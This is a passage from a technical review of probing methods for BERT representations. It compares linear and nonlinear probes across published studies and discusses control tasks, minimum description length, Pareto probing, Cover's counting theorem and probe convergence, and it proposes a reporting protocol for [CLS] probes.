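For a given question, $a \cdot u$ is the same for every passage, so only $b \cdot v$ affects the ranking, and the probe would rank the passages in the same order for every question. Ma and colleagues got their best results by giving the classifier $u$, $v$, their absolute difference $|u-v|$ and their elementwise product $u * v$. With these features, even a logistic regression can compare the two texts. The 1–2 percent is therefore the gain from adding a hidden layer when the features already compare the texts.

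### Original GLUE labels

Roh and colleagues, who imposed checkerboard labels that a linear classifier could not learn, also tested their method on the original labels of SST-2, RTE, MRPC and QNLI. Three of the four classifiers below used the same compressed version of a frozen BERT vector. The fourth, LoRA, changes the vectors themselves by adding small trainable matrices inside the encoder.

| Classifier | Trainable parameters | Average score |
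|---|---|---|
| SQUARE | 49 | 0.686 |
| MLP | 5,041 | 0.686 |
| Explicit quadratic | 445 | 0.673 |
| LoRA | 221,953 | 0.755 |

All three frozen classifiers are nonlinear, so these scores don't measure the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Explicit products of features had no advantage over an ordinary MLP on natural labels, although they helped a lot on the checkerboard. Roh and colleagues also say that their gains on imposed labels should not be generalised to natural ones.

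Even this is a weak test, because the compressed vectors contained little that any of the classifiers could use, and classifiers that are all near the baseline will score about the same whatever the shape of their boundaries. All three scored between 82% and 83% on SST-2, but the MLP reached only about 54% on RTE, 57% on QNLI and an F1 of 81 on MRPC. Those three results are at or not far above what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. The compression probably discarded a lot, since the 2019 experiment that trained only BERT's output layers reached 74.5% on QNLI.

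### Neighbours and trees

In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier on final-layer [CLS] vectors from FinBERT, a BERT model for Finnish. The linear classifier was logistic regression. The nonlinear one was k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which labels a text based on the training texts with the closest vectors and can therefore draw curved boundaries. They tuned both classifiers by cross-validation and repeated each experiment on five random samples.

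They wanted to find out whether further pretraining improves FinBERT, and they published classification scores only for logistic regression. The improvements they report imply that, before any further pretraining, a logistic regression trained on 500 labelled examples was about 96% accurate at telling treaties from statutes. Always choosing the more common class would be right about 77% of the time. On a harder task, picking which of 15 ministries was responsible for a parliamentary answer, the implied accuracy is about 48%. An MLP or k-NN score would be informative on this second task, because the linear probe leaves so much room for improvement.

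Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, report scores for both linear and nonlinear classifiers, but their vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding, a newer text encoder than BERT. They split French accident reports into short statements of fact and trained classifiers to label each one as a work situation, an unfavourable condition, an accident event or a consequence. The nonlinear classifiers were random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on TF–IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight.

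The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the four labels. The training data came from about 6,000 reports on construction accidents. The "new sources" are reports from two other industries and from a private company.

| Classifier | Qwen3, construction | Qwen3, new sources | TF–IDF, construction | TF–IDF, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.3 | 76.9 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
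| XGBoost | 80.0 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Random forest | 70.2 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 51.7 |

Logistic regression scored at least six points higher than the other classifiers in every comparison. Yapi and colleagues tuned each classifier separately. They also kept all statements from the same report together in either the training or the validation data, so leakage between those statements can't explain the ranking.

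These results are good evidence that a linear probe can be the best practical choice, but weaker evidence about whether the vectors hold nonlinear information. A decision tree usually tests one number of the vector at a time, so it needs a great many splits to approximate a slanted boundary, such as one that depends on the sum of a hundred numbers. Unlike an MLP, a limited set of trees or k-NN can't reproduce every linear probe, so either may extract less V-information than a linear probe does.

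Fine-tuning the whole encoder raised the score on construction reports from 86.3 to 91.9, so the text contained more information about the labels than the linear probe used. The trees didn't recover that information from the frozen vectors. An MLP might have recovered some of it, but Yapi and colleagues didn't train one on those vectors.

### Single words

The broadest comparison of linear probes and MLPs uses the vectors of individual words. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe predicts a grammatical property of one word in a sentence, such as the past tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". The probe's input is a weighted sum of that word's vectors from all the layers, and training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe.

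The study's standard probe, an MLP with 50 ReLU units, averaged 90.4% accuracy on multilingual BERT. The study also tested two linear probes, one without the ReLU and one without any hidden layer, and two larger MLPs, one with 100 hidden units and one with a second hidden layer. Each of these averaged less than 0.25 points above or below the standard probe.

The study's controls are fairly strong. No target word appears in both the training and test sets of a task, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which words are plural. The same MLP scored 67.0% on a multilingual BERT with random weights, and always guessing the most common label scored 41.0%. Most of what the probes found must therefore come from BERT's pretraining.

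An average over 247 tasks could hide a few large gaps. Each task has only 200 test sentences, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two points, and a real gap of three points on one task would be hard to tell from noise. The average is much more precise, and it rules out MLPs doing much better on most of these properties unless they do much worse on the others.

On some tasks the MLP was much less accurate than Stanza, a set of language-analysis tools trained for such tasks. It identified the case of Arabic adjectives with 65.8% accuracy, compared with Stanza's 81.6%. For the gender of Icelandic adjectives, the scores were 67.5% and 82.1%. Stanza probably had more training data than the probe's 2,000 sentences, so the gap may not be due entirely to information missing from the vectors. But it does show that a probe with a hidden layer can still fail to recover information that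 is in the sentence.

### Pairs of words

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, probed the English BERT base model on one task about single words and two about pairs. To find out how few dimensions a probe needs, they reduced the vectors for each task to the smallest number of dimensions at which an MLP stayed within five points of its best accuracy. In an appendix, they trained linear probes with the same number of dimensions, so the two kinds of probe can be compared directly.

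The table gives accuracy in percent on final-layer vectors. The last column is the gap on control tasks, where the labels are arbitrary, so a probe can score well only by memorising the label for each word or pair. The control tasks needed different numbers of dimensions from the real tasks.

| Label | Dimensions | MLP | Linear | Gap | Gap on arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of a word | 10 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 14 |
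| Type of grammatical relation between two words | 6 | 88 | 86 | 2 | 3 |
| Whether one word depends grammatically on another | 20 | 76 | 72 | 4 | 1 |

The MLP was much better than the linear probe at memorising arbitrary parts of speech, but no better at predicting the real ones. On grammatical dependence, its lead was four points on the real labels and only one on the arbitrary labels, so memorising words is unlikely to explain the four-point gap. The dependence task also had the largest gap in most of the other layers that Hernandez and Andreas tested, at ten points in layer 0, eight in layer 1, three in layer 4 and six in layer 8.

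A linear probe is at a disadvantage on this task for much the same reason as in passage ranking. It receives the two words' vectors side by side and adds up a score for each. It can learn that one word looks like a verb that takes an object and the other looks like an object, but it cannot detect whether that object belongs to that verb. An MLP can combine features of the two words, as Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes did for subject–verb agreement.

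The gaps in the table are for reduced vectors. The gaps on all 768 numbers could be larger, but the five-point limit restricts how much larger. On the full vectors, a linear probe scored 88% on part of speech and an MLP can't have scored more than about 90%, so the gap is at most about two points. The same calculation gives at most four points for the type of relation and eight for grammatical dependence.

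Hernandez and Andreas call the encodings "low-dimensional but nonlinear" in a footnote, but conclude in their appendix that most of the relevant variables are linear. Their numbers fit the appendix's conclusion better.

### An RBF kernel for syntax trees

A study of whole syntax trees reports larger gains. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, started from a linear method that Hewitt and Manning had introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix $B$ so that the distance between two words' transformed vectors,

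$$D_{ij} = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert,$$

matches the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's syntax tree. An algorithm then connects the words into a predicted tree, keeping the total distance as short as possible. White and colleagues replaced $D_{ij}$ with distances based on nonlinear kernels. For the RBF kernel the new distance is

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

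where $\sigma$ sets the scale. The matrix $B$ stays the same size, so the nonlinear probe has no more parameters than the linear one. The table shows the percentage of tree connections that each probe recovered from multilingual BERT's final layer:

| Language | Linear | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel | RBF minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 2.6 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 4.8 |
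| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 3.2 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 3.2 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 8.4 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 2.8 |

The RBF kernel's gain is statistically significant in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggest that the RBF kernel works so well because it resembles BERT's attention formula.

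But the formula for $d_{ij}$ doesn't support the first conclusion. Whenever $D_{ij}$ increases, so does $d_{ij}$, so for any given $B$, the linear and RBF distances rank the pairs of words in the same order. The predicted tree is the shortest way of connecting the words, which depends only on this order. A linear probe with the same $B$ can therefore produce every tree that the RBF probe can.

The RBF probe must have scored higher because its training arrived at a better $B$. The distance $d_{ij}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so once two words are far apart, moving them further has almost no effect on the loss. Training then concentrates on pairs of words that are close together in the tree, and those pairs determine which connections the probe gets right. White and colleagues use this effect to explain why a second measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs,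 fell in English, Finnish and Korean. They also used regularisation with the kernel, which may account for part of the gain.

The polynomial kernel can change the order of the distances, so it's a better test of nonlinear encoding. The probe using it recovered more connections than the linear probe in English and Tamil and fewer in the other four languages. White and colleagues didn't run a random-label control, because the standard control tasks assign labels to words and don't apply to trees.

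The linear structural probe is nonlinear in the two vectors taken together, because the squared distance it computes includes products of numbers from both. As in passage ranking, the comparison between the vectors is built into the probe, and there is little sign that further nonlinearity helps.

### How often the gap is large

| Vectors and label | Nonlinear probe | Gap in points | Main caution |
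|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged BERT vectors, SentEval tasks (Ma and colleagues) | MLP | no significant change | no MLP scores |
| Averaged BERT vectors, passage ranking (Ma and colleagues) | MLP | 1–2 percent | inputs already include products |
| Compressed BERT vectors, original GLUE labels (Roh and colleagues) | SQUARE, MLP, quadratic | unknown | no linear probe |
| FinBERT [CLS], topic and document type (Luisto and colleagues) | k-NN | unknown | scores for logistic regression only |
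| Qwen3 text vectors, accident facts (Yapi and colleagues) | XGBoost, random forest | −6.3, −16.1 | trees can't easily imitate a linear probe |
| Multilingual BERT word vectors, grammar (Acs and colleagues) | MLPs | under 0.25 | average of 247 tasks |
| BERT word vectors, part of speech (Hernandez and Andreas) | MLP | 0 | reduced vectors |
| BERT word pairs, relation type and dependence (Hernandez and Andreas) | MLP | 2 and 4 | reduced vectors |
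| Multilingual BERT word pairs, syntax trees (White and colleagues) | RBF kernel | 2.6 to 8.4 | a linear probe can produce the same trees |

Large gaps between linear and nonlinear probes seem rare for properties of a single word or sentence. The evidence is best for grammatical properties such as tense, number and part of speech, where the gap is close to zero. A gap of several points is most likely for relations between two vectors, because a linear probe cannot compare them.

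This distinction probably favours linear probes on [CLS], because BERT may have compared the two sentences before the probe receives its single vector.

Next-sentence prediction is the task most likely to show a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes on [CLS] itself, since BERT's own nonlinear readout did much better at it than Nastase and Merlo's linear probe. But the two results came from different data and models, and the readout also had the advantage of being trained with the encoder throughout pretraining. Training a linear probe and an MLP on the same frozen [CLS] vectors and sentence pairs would show how much of the difference remains.

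Entailment is a less promising candidate, even though its frozen scores are far below its fine-tuned ones. This is because the frozen [CLS] classifier that did so badly on MNLI in 2019 probably already had a hidden layer. If [CLS] holds the missing information in a nonlinear form, one hidden layer wasn't enough to extract it.

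## How probe capacity, data and optimisation change the score

Suppose an MLP predicts tense from frozen [CLS] vectors with 90% accuracy and a linear probe does so with 86%. The MLP may score higher because the vectors encode some tense information that only a nonlinear boundary can separate, because the MLP learned more of the task from its training labels, or because the linear probe stopped training too early. The accuracies are consistent with all three explanations, so a study needs controls on the probes as well as on the vectors.

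### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe does on labels that the encoder can't have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they built such a control task as follows:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing the 45 tags as often as they occur in real text. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it then stays one in every sentence.
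2. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
3. Score the probe on new sentences, where it can beat chance only by recognising a word and remembering its tag.
4. Subtract this score from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The table shows their results in percent for the first contextual layer of ELMo. A rank-10 linear probe can use only ten directions of the vector.

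| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The MLP has a lot of spare capacity for memorising words, so its 0.1-point lead on the real tags is weak evidence of nonlinear encoding. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its score on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

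Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its high score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore also compared the probes' mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular because the word is part of a company's name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the MLP produced the wrong tag by adding a combination that wasn't in the vector.

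Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which multiplies features of the two words. After they chose settings that favoured selectivity, the MLP scored 90.5% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. Only an MLP with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe, scoring 92.8%. They conclude that some information about syntax trees is not available to a bilinear function, but the change of settings eliminated the one-layer MLP's lead and cut the two-layer MLP's lead from 4.9 points to 1.8.

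Adding layers to a probe can also change which properties seem best encoded. In *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021), classifiers predicted the links of a syntax tree from BERT's word vectors. For links between a word and a preposition that modifies it, the AUC was 0.70 with a linear classifier, 0.72 with one hidden layer and 0.98 with two. Among five types of link, this type ranked second with the linear classifier and last with two hidden layers. When Hou and Sachan replaced BERT's vectors with vectors computed from the trees themselves, the AUC rose from 0.56 with a linear classifier to 0.96 with two hidden layers. The linear classifier scored low even on vectors that certainly contained the tree, so its score is a poor measure of how much syntax BERT encodes.

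### The control problem for whole sentences

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because words recur. A probe can learn in training that "dog" is labelled a preposition and apply that label in the test. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each sentence gets its own random label, a probe of any capacity scores at chance on new sentences, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this outcome for small networks trained on formal tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). Its control, which shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, gave average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2% on parity. This control is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure what the probe could memorise.

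The *Holmes* benchmark, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), applied random labels across 208 datasets, some of which label whole sentences. Linear probes had an average selectivity of 0.31. For sentence-level labels, most of this selectivity probably reflects how far the probes score above chance.

A better control attaches the random labels to something that recurs across sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea in a different setting, where probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help solve a task when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among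 states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. The probes' AUC exceeded that of this second control by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

To build a control task for tense at [CLS], a researcher could assign each main verb a random tense label. If "walk" were assigned "past", both "she walks" and "she walked" would be labelled past. A probe could succeed on new sentences by identifying the verb and memorising its label, much as in the original control task. The researcher could instead assign random labels to subjects or, for artificial sentences, to templates.

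A weakness of this control is that its score depends on the vector as well as the probe. The labels are random, but they depend on words encoded in the vectors, and some vectors make words much easier to identify than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection to control tasks in general. Its method, which trains a prompt for a language model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

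The problem could be severe for [CLS]. In Nastase and Merlo's tests, a linear probe identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained about twice as well from averaged token vectors as from [CLS], though both scores were very low. A probe would probably also score lower on a verb-based control task when using [CLS], which would make it look more selective. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on one vector than for comparing two vectors.

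### Untrained encoders and neighbouring words

Randomising the encoder instead of the labels is another way to find out what the probe contributes. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for one on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising individual words.

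Acs and colleagues found a much larger gap, 23 points, in multilingual BERT. Random networks differ in what they preserve, so the baseline has to match the encoder under study. In an untrained BERT, attention from [CLS] would be nearly uniform, so its vector would be roughly a scrambled average of the word vectors. That makes it a reasonable baseline for what a probe can learn from a bag of words. Keeping the pretrained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them makes the baseline stronger, because those vectors already carry some of the words' meaning.

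A higher probe score on BERT than on an untrained encoder still doesn't show that BERT has computed a grammatical property, because the probe may be inferring the property from neighbouring words encoded in the vector. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained small MLPs to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone, choosing from 8,282 possible words. The MLPs identified the next word 62.3% of the time from layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time from layer 2. For words three positions away, accuracy was still 14.7% from the best layer, compared with about 6% from the context-free layer.

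A probe with enough information about neighbouring words might learn to infer a word's grammatical role from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. An untrained encoder also mixes in context, but a probe may score higher on a trained encoder only because the trained one preserves the neighbouring words better.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether a restricted probe does better on vectors that already encode the structure. With up to 512 or 1,024 training examples, depending on the task, probes on BERT's context-free layer did better than probes on layer 6, which is contextual. Layer 6 gave better results only with more data. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that simple cues, such as the word "the", are easier to learn from vectors that identify each word clearly. A score from one very small training set could therefore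 give the wrong ranking of layers.

The [CLS] vector records individual words less well than the token vectors do, so the hypothesis in its literal form is less of a concern there. But a probe for tense only needs to detect that the sentence contains some past-tense verb, not which one, and BERT's context-free vectors already encode much of that information. An average of those vectors, the baseline already suggested for conditional probing, would test for this too.

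### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how difficult the labels were to learn from the vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) combine accuracy and difficulty in one measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, a probe learns it from a few examples and can then encode the remaining labels in fewer bits.

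The online version of the method needs only an ordinary probe. The researcher divides the labelled examples into blocks that end at positions $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes, because there is no trained probe yet. A probe trained on the first block then predicts the second, a new probe trained on both predicts the third, and so on. The total is

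$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The probe always predicts labels it hasn't yet seen, so memorising earlier ones doesn't help unless they say something about later ones.

Here is an invented example with 1,600 sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present:

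| Sentences | Linear, bits each | Linear, total | MLP, bits each | MLP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.95 | 95 | 1.50 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 0.85 | 170 | 1.20 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.85 | 340 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.65 | 520 | 0.60 | 480 |
| All | | 1,185 | | 1,310 |

The MLP ends with a lower loss than the linear probe, but its code is longer because it overfits the early blocks. If both losses stayed at their final values, the MLP would make up the 125-bit difference after another 2,500 sentences. Which probe has the shorter code therefore depends on the size of the dataset, so the per-block losses are worth publishing along with the total description length.

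In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo's context-free layer, an MLP predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and Hewitt and Liang's random tags with 96.3%, so by accuracy the random tags looked better encoded. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as one would expect. It was shorter for the real tags across all ten MLP sizes, while accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of them.

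Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. Starting from 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The variational code depends on an assumption about which weights are likely before training, so the online code is easier to defend. The online code is also simpler to run.

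### Accuracy against complexity

A single score, such as selectivity or description length, fixes the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) avoid fixing this trade-off by training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. One encoder is clearly better than another for a task if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity.

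They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank or nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of its weight matrix. For MLPs, they shuffled the training labels and counted how many the probe could memorise.

Their results are a reason not to choose a probe just because it is the simplest. With a tight limit on the nuclear norm, the best vectors for part-of-speech tagging were one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. Looking up each word's usual tag in a dictionary was 86% accurate in English, so the task hardly requires an encoder. On dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the whole tree, BERT had the expected clear advantage. The area under its frontier was 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText, although BERT was slightly behind in Marathi.

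Plotting each [CLS] probe's score against its complexity, measured by how well it can memorise shuffled labels, could show whether an MLP needs 10 hidden units or 1,000 to outperform a linear probe. An advantage is less convincing if it appears only when the MLP can memorise all the shuffled labels. The comparison also needs a large enough training set, because with a few hundred sentences a linear probe on 768 numbers can memorise the shuffled labels too, and both probes would have the same measured complexity.

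### When a perfect linear fit means little

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the size at which this happens. It counts how many ways of assigning two labels to $m$ points a hyperplane can separate. For points in $n$ dimensions and a classifier with a bias, the number is

$$D(m,n) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

The formula is exact if the points are in general position, which here means that no $n+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on a line. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is an upper bound for any other arrangement.

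*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's derivation, which adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing $m$ points that a hyperplane can separate. If one such hyperplane can pass through the new point, then tilting it slightly to either side allows both labels for that point. Otherwise only one label works. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

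$$D(m+1,n) = D(m,n) + D(m,n-1)$$

For four points in a plane, the count is $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the same-sign labels that the linear probe could not fit in the four-point example, and the same labels with the two classes swapped.

With BERT's 768 dimensions, a linear probe can separate all labellings of up to 769 points. After that the proportion falls very quickly:

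| Sentences | Share of all labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | under 0.01% |

A linear probe can fit 500 training sentences perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect training score at that size is almost no evidence of a pattern. Only the held-out scores are informative in Luisto and colleagues' smallest experiments, which use 500 labelled texts. On 10,000 varied sentences with balanced labels, a perfect training score would be strong evidence of a pattern in those sentences.

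Real [CLS] vectors may not be in general position. Sentences from a few templates can lie close to a much smaller subspace, and duplicates with different labels can't be separated. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable and that the exact number is harder to find. This makes arbitrary labels harder to fit perfectly, but a label tied to the template can still be trivially separable.

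Perfect separation on a large training set doesn't show how well a linear probe will do on new examples. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, present a method that groups training vectors with the same label into clusters whose convex hulls don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, hyperplanes can separate every pair of labels. They applied it to BERT's word vectors on five tasks, with between 4,282 and 42,081 training examples. For the base model, the labels were linearly separable on all five, and a linear classifier fitted the training data with 100% accuracy.

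An MLP had the best test accuracy every time. On the task of predicting a preposition's role, the best MLP averaged 77.5%, while logistic regression scored between 75.9% and 76.6%. Both were far below the perfect training score.

This result is weaker evidence for nonlinear encoding than it may seem. The MLP's lead on the preposition task is four to seven of the 457 test examples. Zhou and Srikumar also compared one linear classifier with 20 MLPs and picked the best by test accuracy. If all 21 had been equally good, an MLP would still have come first about 95% of the time.

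The distance between clusters was a better guide to accuracy than their separability. Fine-tuning BERT for part-of-speech tagging raised the smallest distance between clusters from 0.30 to 0.77 and test accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0%. Both also rose on the other four tasks.

### Scaling, penalties and convergence

A linear score can also be too low because training never reached the best linear probe. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) used a single linear map to approximate one feed-forward block of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model whose vectors also have 768 numbers. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, the map explained about 25% of the variance in the block's output ($R^2 \approx 0.25$). The exact least-squares solution explained 95%. Relying on the trained map would therefore have overstated the block's nonlinearity by about 70 percentage points.

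Whipp traces the failure to the very uneven variance of the inputs. The largest variance in any direction was about 30 million times the smallest. To see why this matters, consider gradient descent on squared error with step size $\eta$. Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the share of the initial error left after $t$ steps is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

Training diverges if the step size is much larger than $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any direction. With a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, removing 90% of the error takes about 230 steps in a direction with a hundredth of the largest variance, and 23,000 steps in one with a ten-thousandth. If the label depends on a low-variance direction, a short training run will miss it. Whipp estimates that his linear map needed about 50,000 steps.

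The finding concerns GPT-2 and a regression on whole vectors, so 70 points is not an estimate of the error for [CLS] probes. But the cause could well be present in BERT too, since Nikolaev and Padó found that one direction carried more than half the variance of the pooler output. Slow convergence may also have lowered Lee and colleagues' frozen scores on small tasks.

Standardising the vectors, by subtracting each number's training-set mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes part of the problem. Any linear function of the standardised vector is also a linear function of the original, so standardising doesn't change what an unpenalised linear probe can represent. It also doesn't remove correlations between the numbers, which can still slow down gradient descent. For logistic regression on 768 numbers, a solver that uses curvature information, such as L-BFGS, usually avoids slow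 convergence.

Scaling has a larger effect when the weights are penalised. Suppose two features are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 0.1. The second needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the probe's output, which makes its squared penalty a hundred times as large, so the probe will make little use of it. Nuclear-norm complexity also depends on scale, so a Pareto plot should use standardised vectors too.

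Repeating a vector can change a probe's score. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's context-free vectors to copies of themselves, which doubled their length without adding information. With small training sets, the doubled vectors scored higher than ELMo's first contextual layer, while the original vectors always scored below it. With all the training data, the original vectors scored 72.7% and the doubled ones 72.9%. The copies seem to have mainly changed how fast the probe learned.

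### When an MLP loses to a linear probe

A wide enough MLP could match any linear probe, but a trained MLP often scores lower because its training data is limited and its loss has many local minima.

Zhou and Srikumar's results for BERT-large show both effects. Their preposition task had 4,282 training examples and 46 labels. Ten runs of logistic regression from different starting points scored between 72.2% and 72.4%, while ten runs of an MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 256 units scored between 64.3% and 72.2%. The MLP had about 176,000 weights, almost four times as many as the linear probe, but none of its runs beat the worst linear run. A researcher who trained the MLP only once could have reported that it almost matched the linear probe or that it scored eight points lower, depending on the starting point.

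*Refit the Probe* reports that an MLP recovered a property slightly better than a linear probe in networks trained to represent that property. In other networks the MLP was generally worse, scoring 0.525 in one layer against the linear probe's 0.560. A lower MLP score like this doesn't mean that the encoding is especially linear.

Learning curves for the two probes help to separate these cases. If the MLP starts behind the linear probe and overtakes it as the training set grows, the gap might widen with more data. If the two curves flatten at the same level, more data is unlikely to help the MLP. If the MLP leads only when the training set is large enough for words or templates to recur often, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation, and the random-label control is worth running at each size.

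### A reporting protocol for [CLS]

*Holmes* is a good starting point. Waldis and colleagues repeated each linear probe with five random seeds and reported the spread, the selectivity and the compression, which is the length of a uniform code divided by the description length. They didn't train MLPs, so a study of the linear–nonlinear gap needs some additions:

1. **Vectors.** Name the exact BERT checkpoint and layer. State whether the probe receives the [CLS] vector or the pooler output, and whether BERT read one sentence or two.
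2. **Data.** Give the number of sentences and the label frequencies. Keep sentences from the same document or template together in the training, validation or test set. If the label could follow from a single word, such as the verb, also test on words that don't occur in training.
3. **Linear probe.** Standardise the vectors using the training set only. Choose the penalty on the validation set, and run the solver until further steps don't change the loss. Report training accuracy as well, with Cover's limit of 769 sentences in mind.
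4. **MLP probes.** Try several widths, for example 10, 50 and 250 hidden units, with the same standardised vectors and a comparable search over penalties and learning rates. Choose the width on the validation set. Run at least five seeds and report their range, not just the best one.
5. **Scores.** Report accuracy and log loss for both probes, next to the constant answer. Score both on the same test sentences and count their disagreements. Suppose that, of 1,000 sentences, the MLP alone is right on 50 and the linear probe alone on 30. The gap is 2 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{50+30}/1000$, or 0.9 points.
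6. **Baselines.** Run the same probes on an average of BERT's context-free word vectors and on [CLS] from an encoder with random upper layers. Also run them on [CLS] at layer 0, where the vector is constant. Any success there means that the experiment has an error.
7. **Capacity.** Attach random labels to something that recurs, such as the main verb, and report the control accuracy itself as well as the selectivity. Report how many shuffled training labels each probe can memorise.
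8. **Effort.** Plot loss against training-set size for both probes, and give the online description length with its block sizes.

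## When the information is missing from [CLS] or lies in other tokens

A linear probe can also fail on [CLS] because [CLS] lacks the relevant information. The other tokens' vectors may still hold it in a form a linear probe could use. This would explain why entailment accuracy on MNLI rose from 56.4% to 82.0% when Lee and colleagues (2019) trained the top three layers, which could draw on every token.

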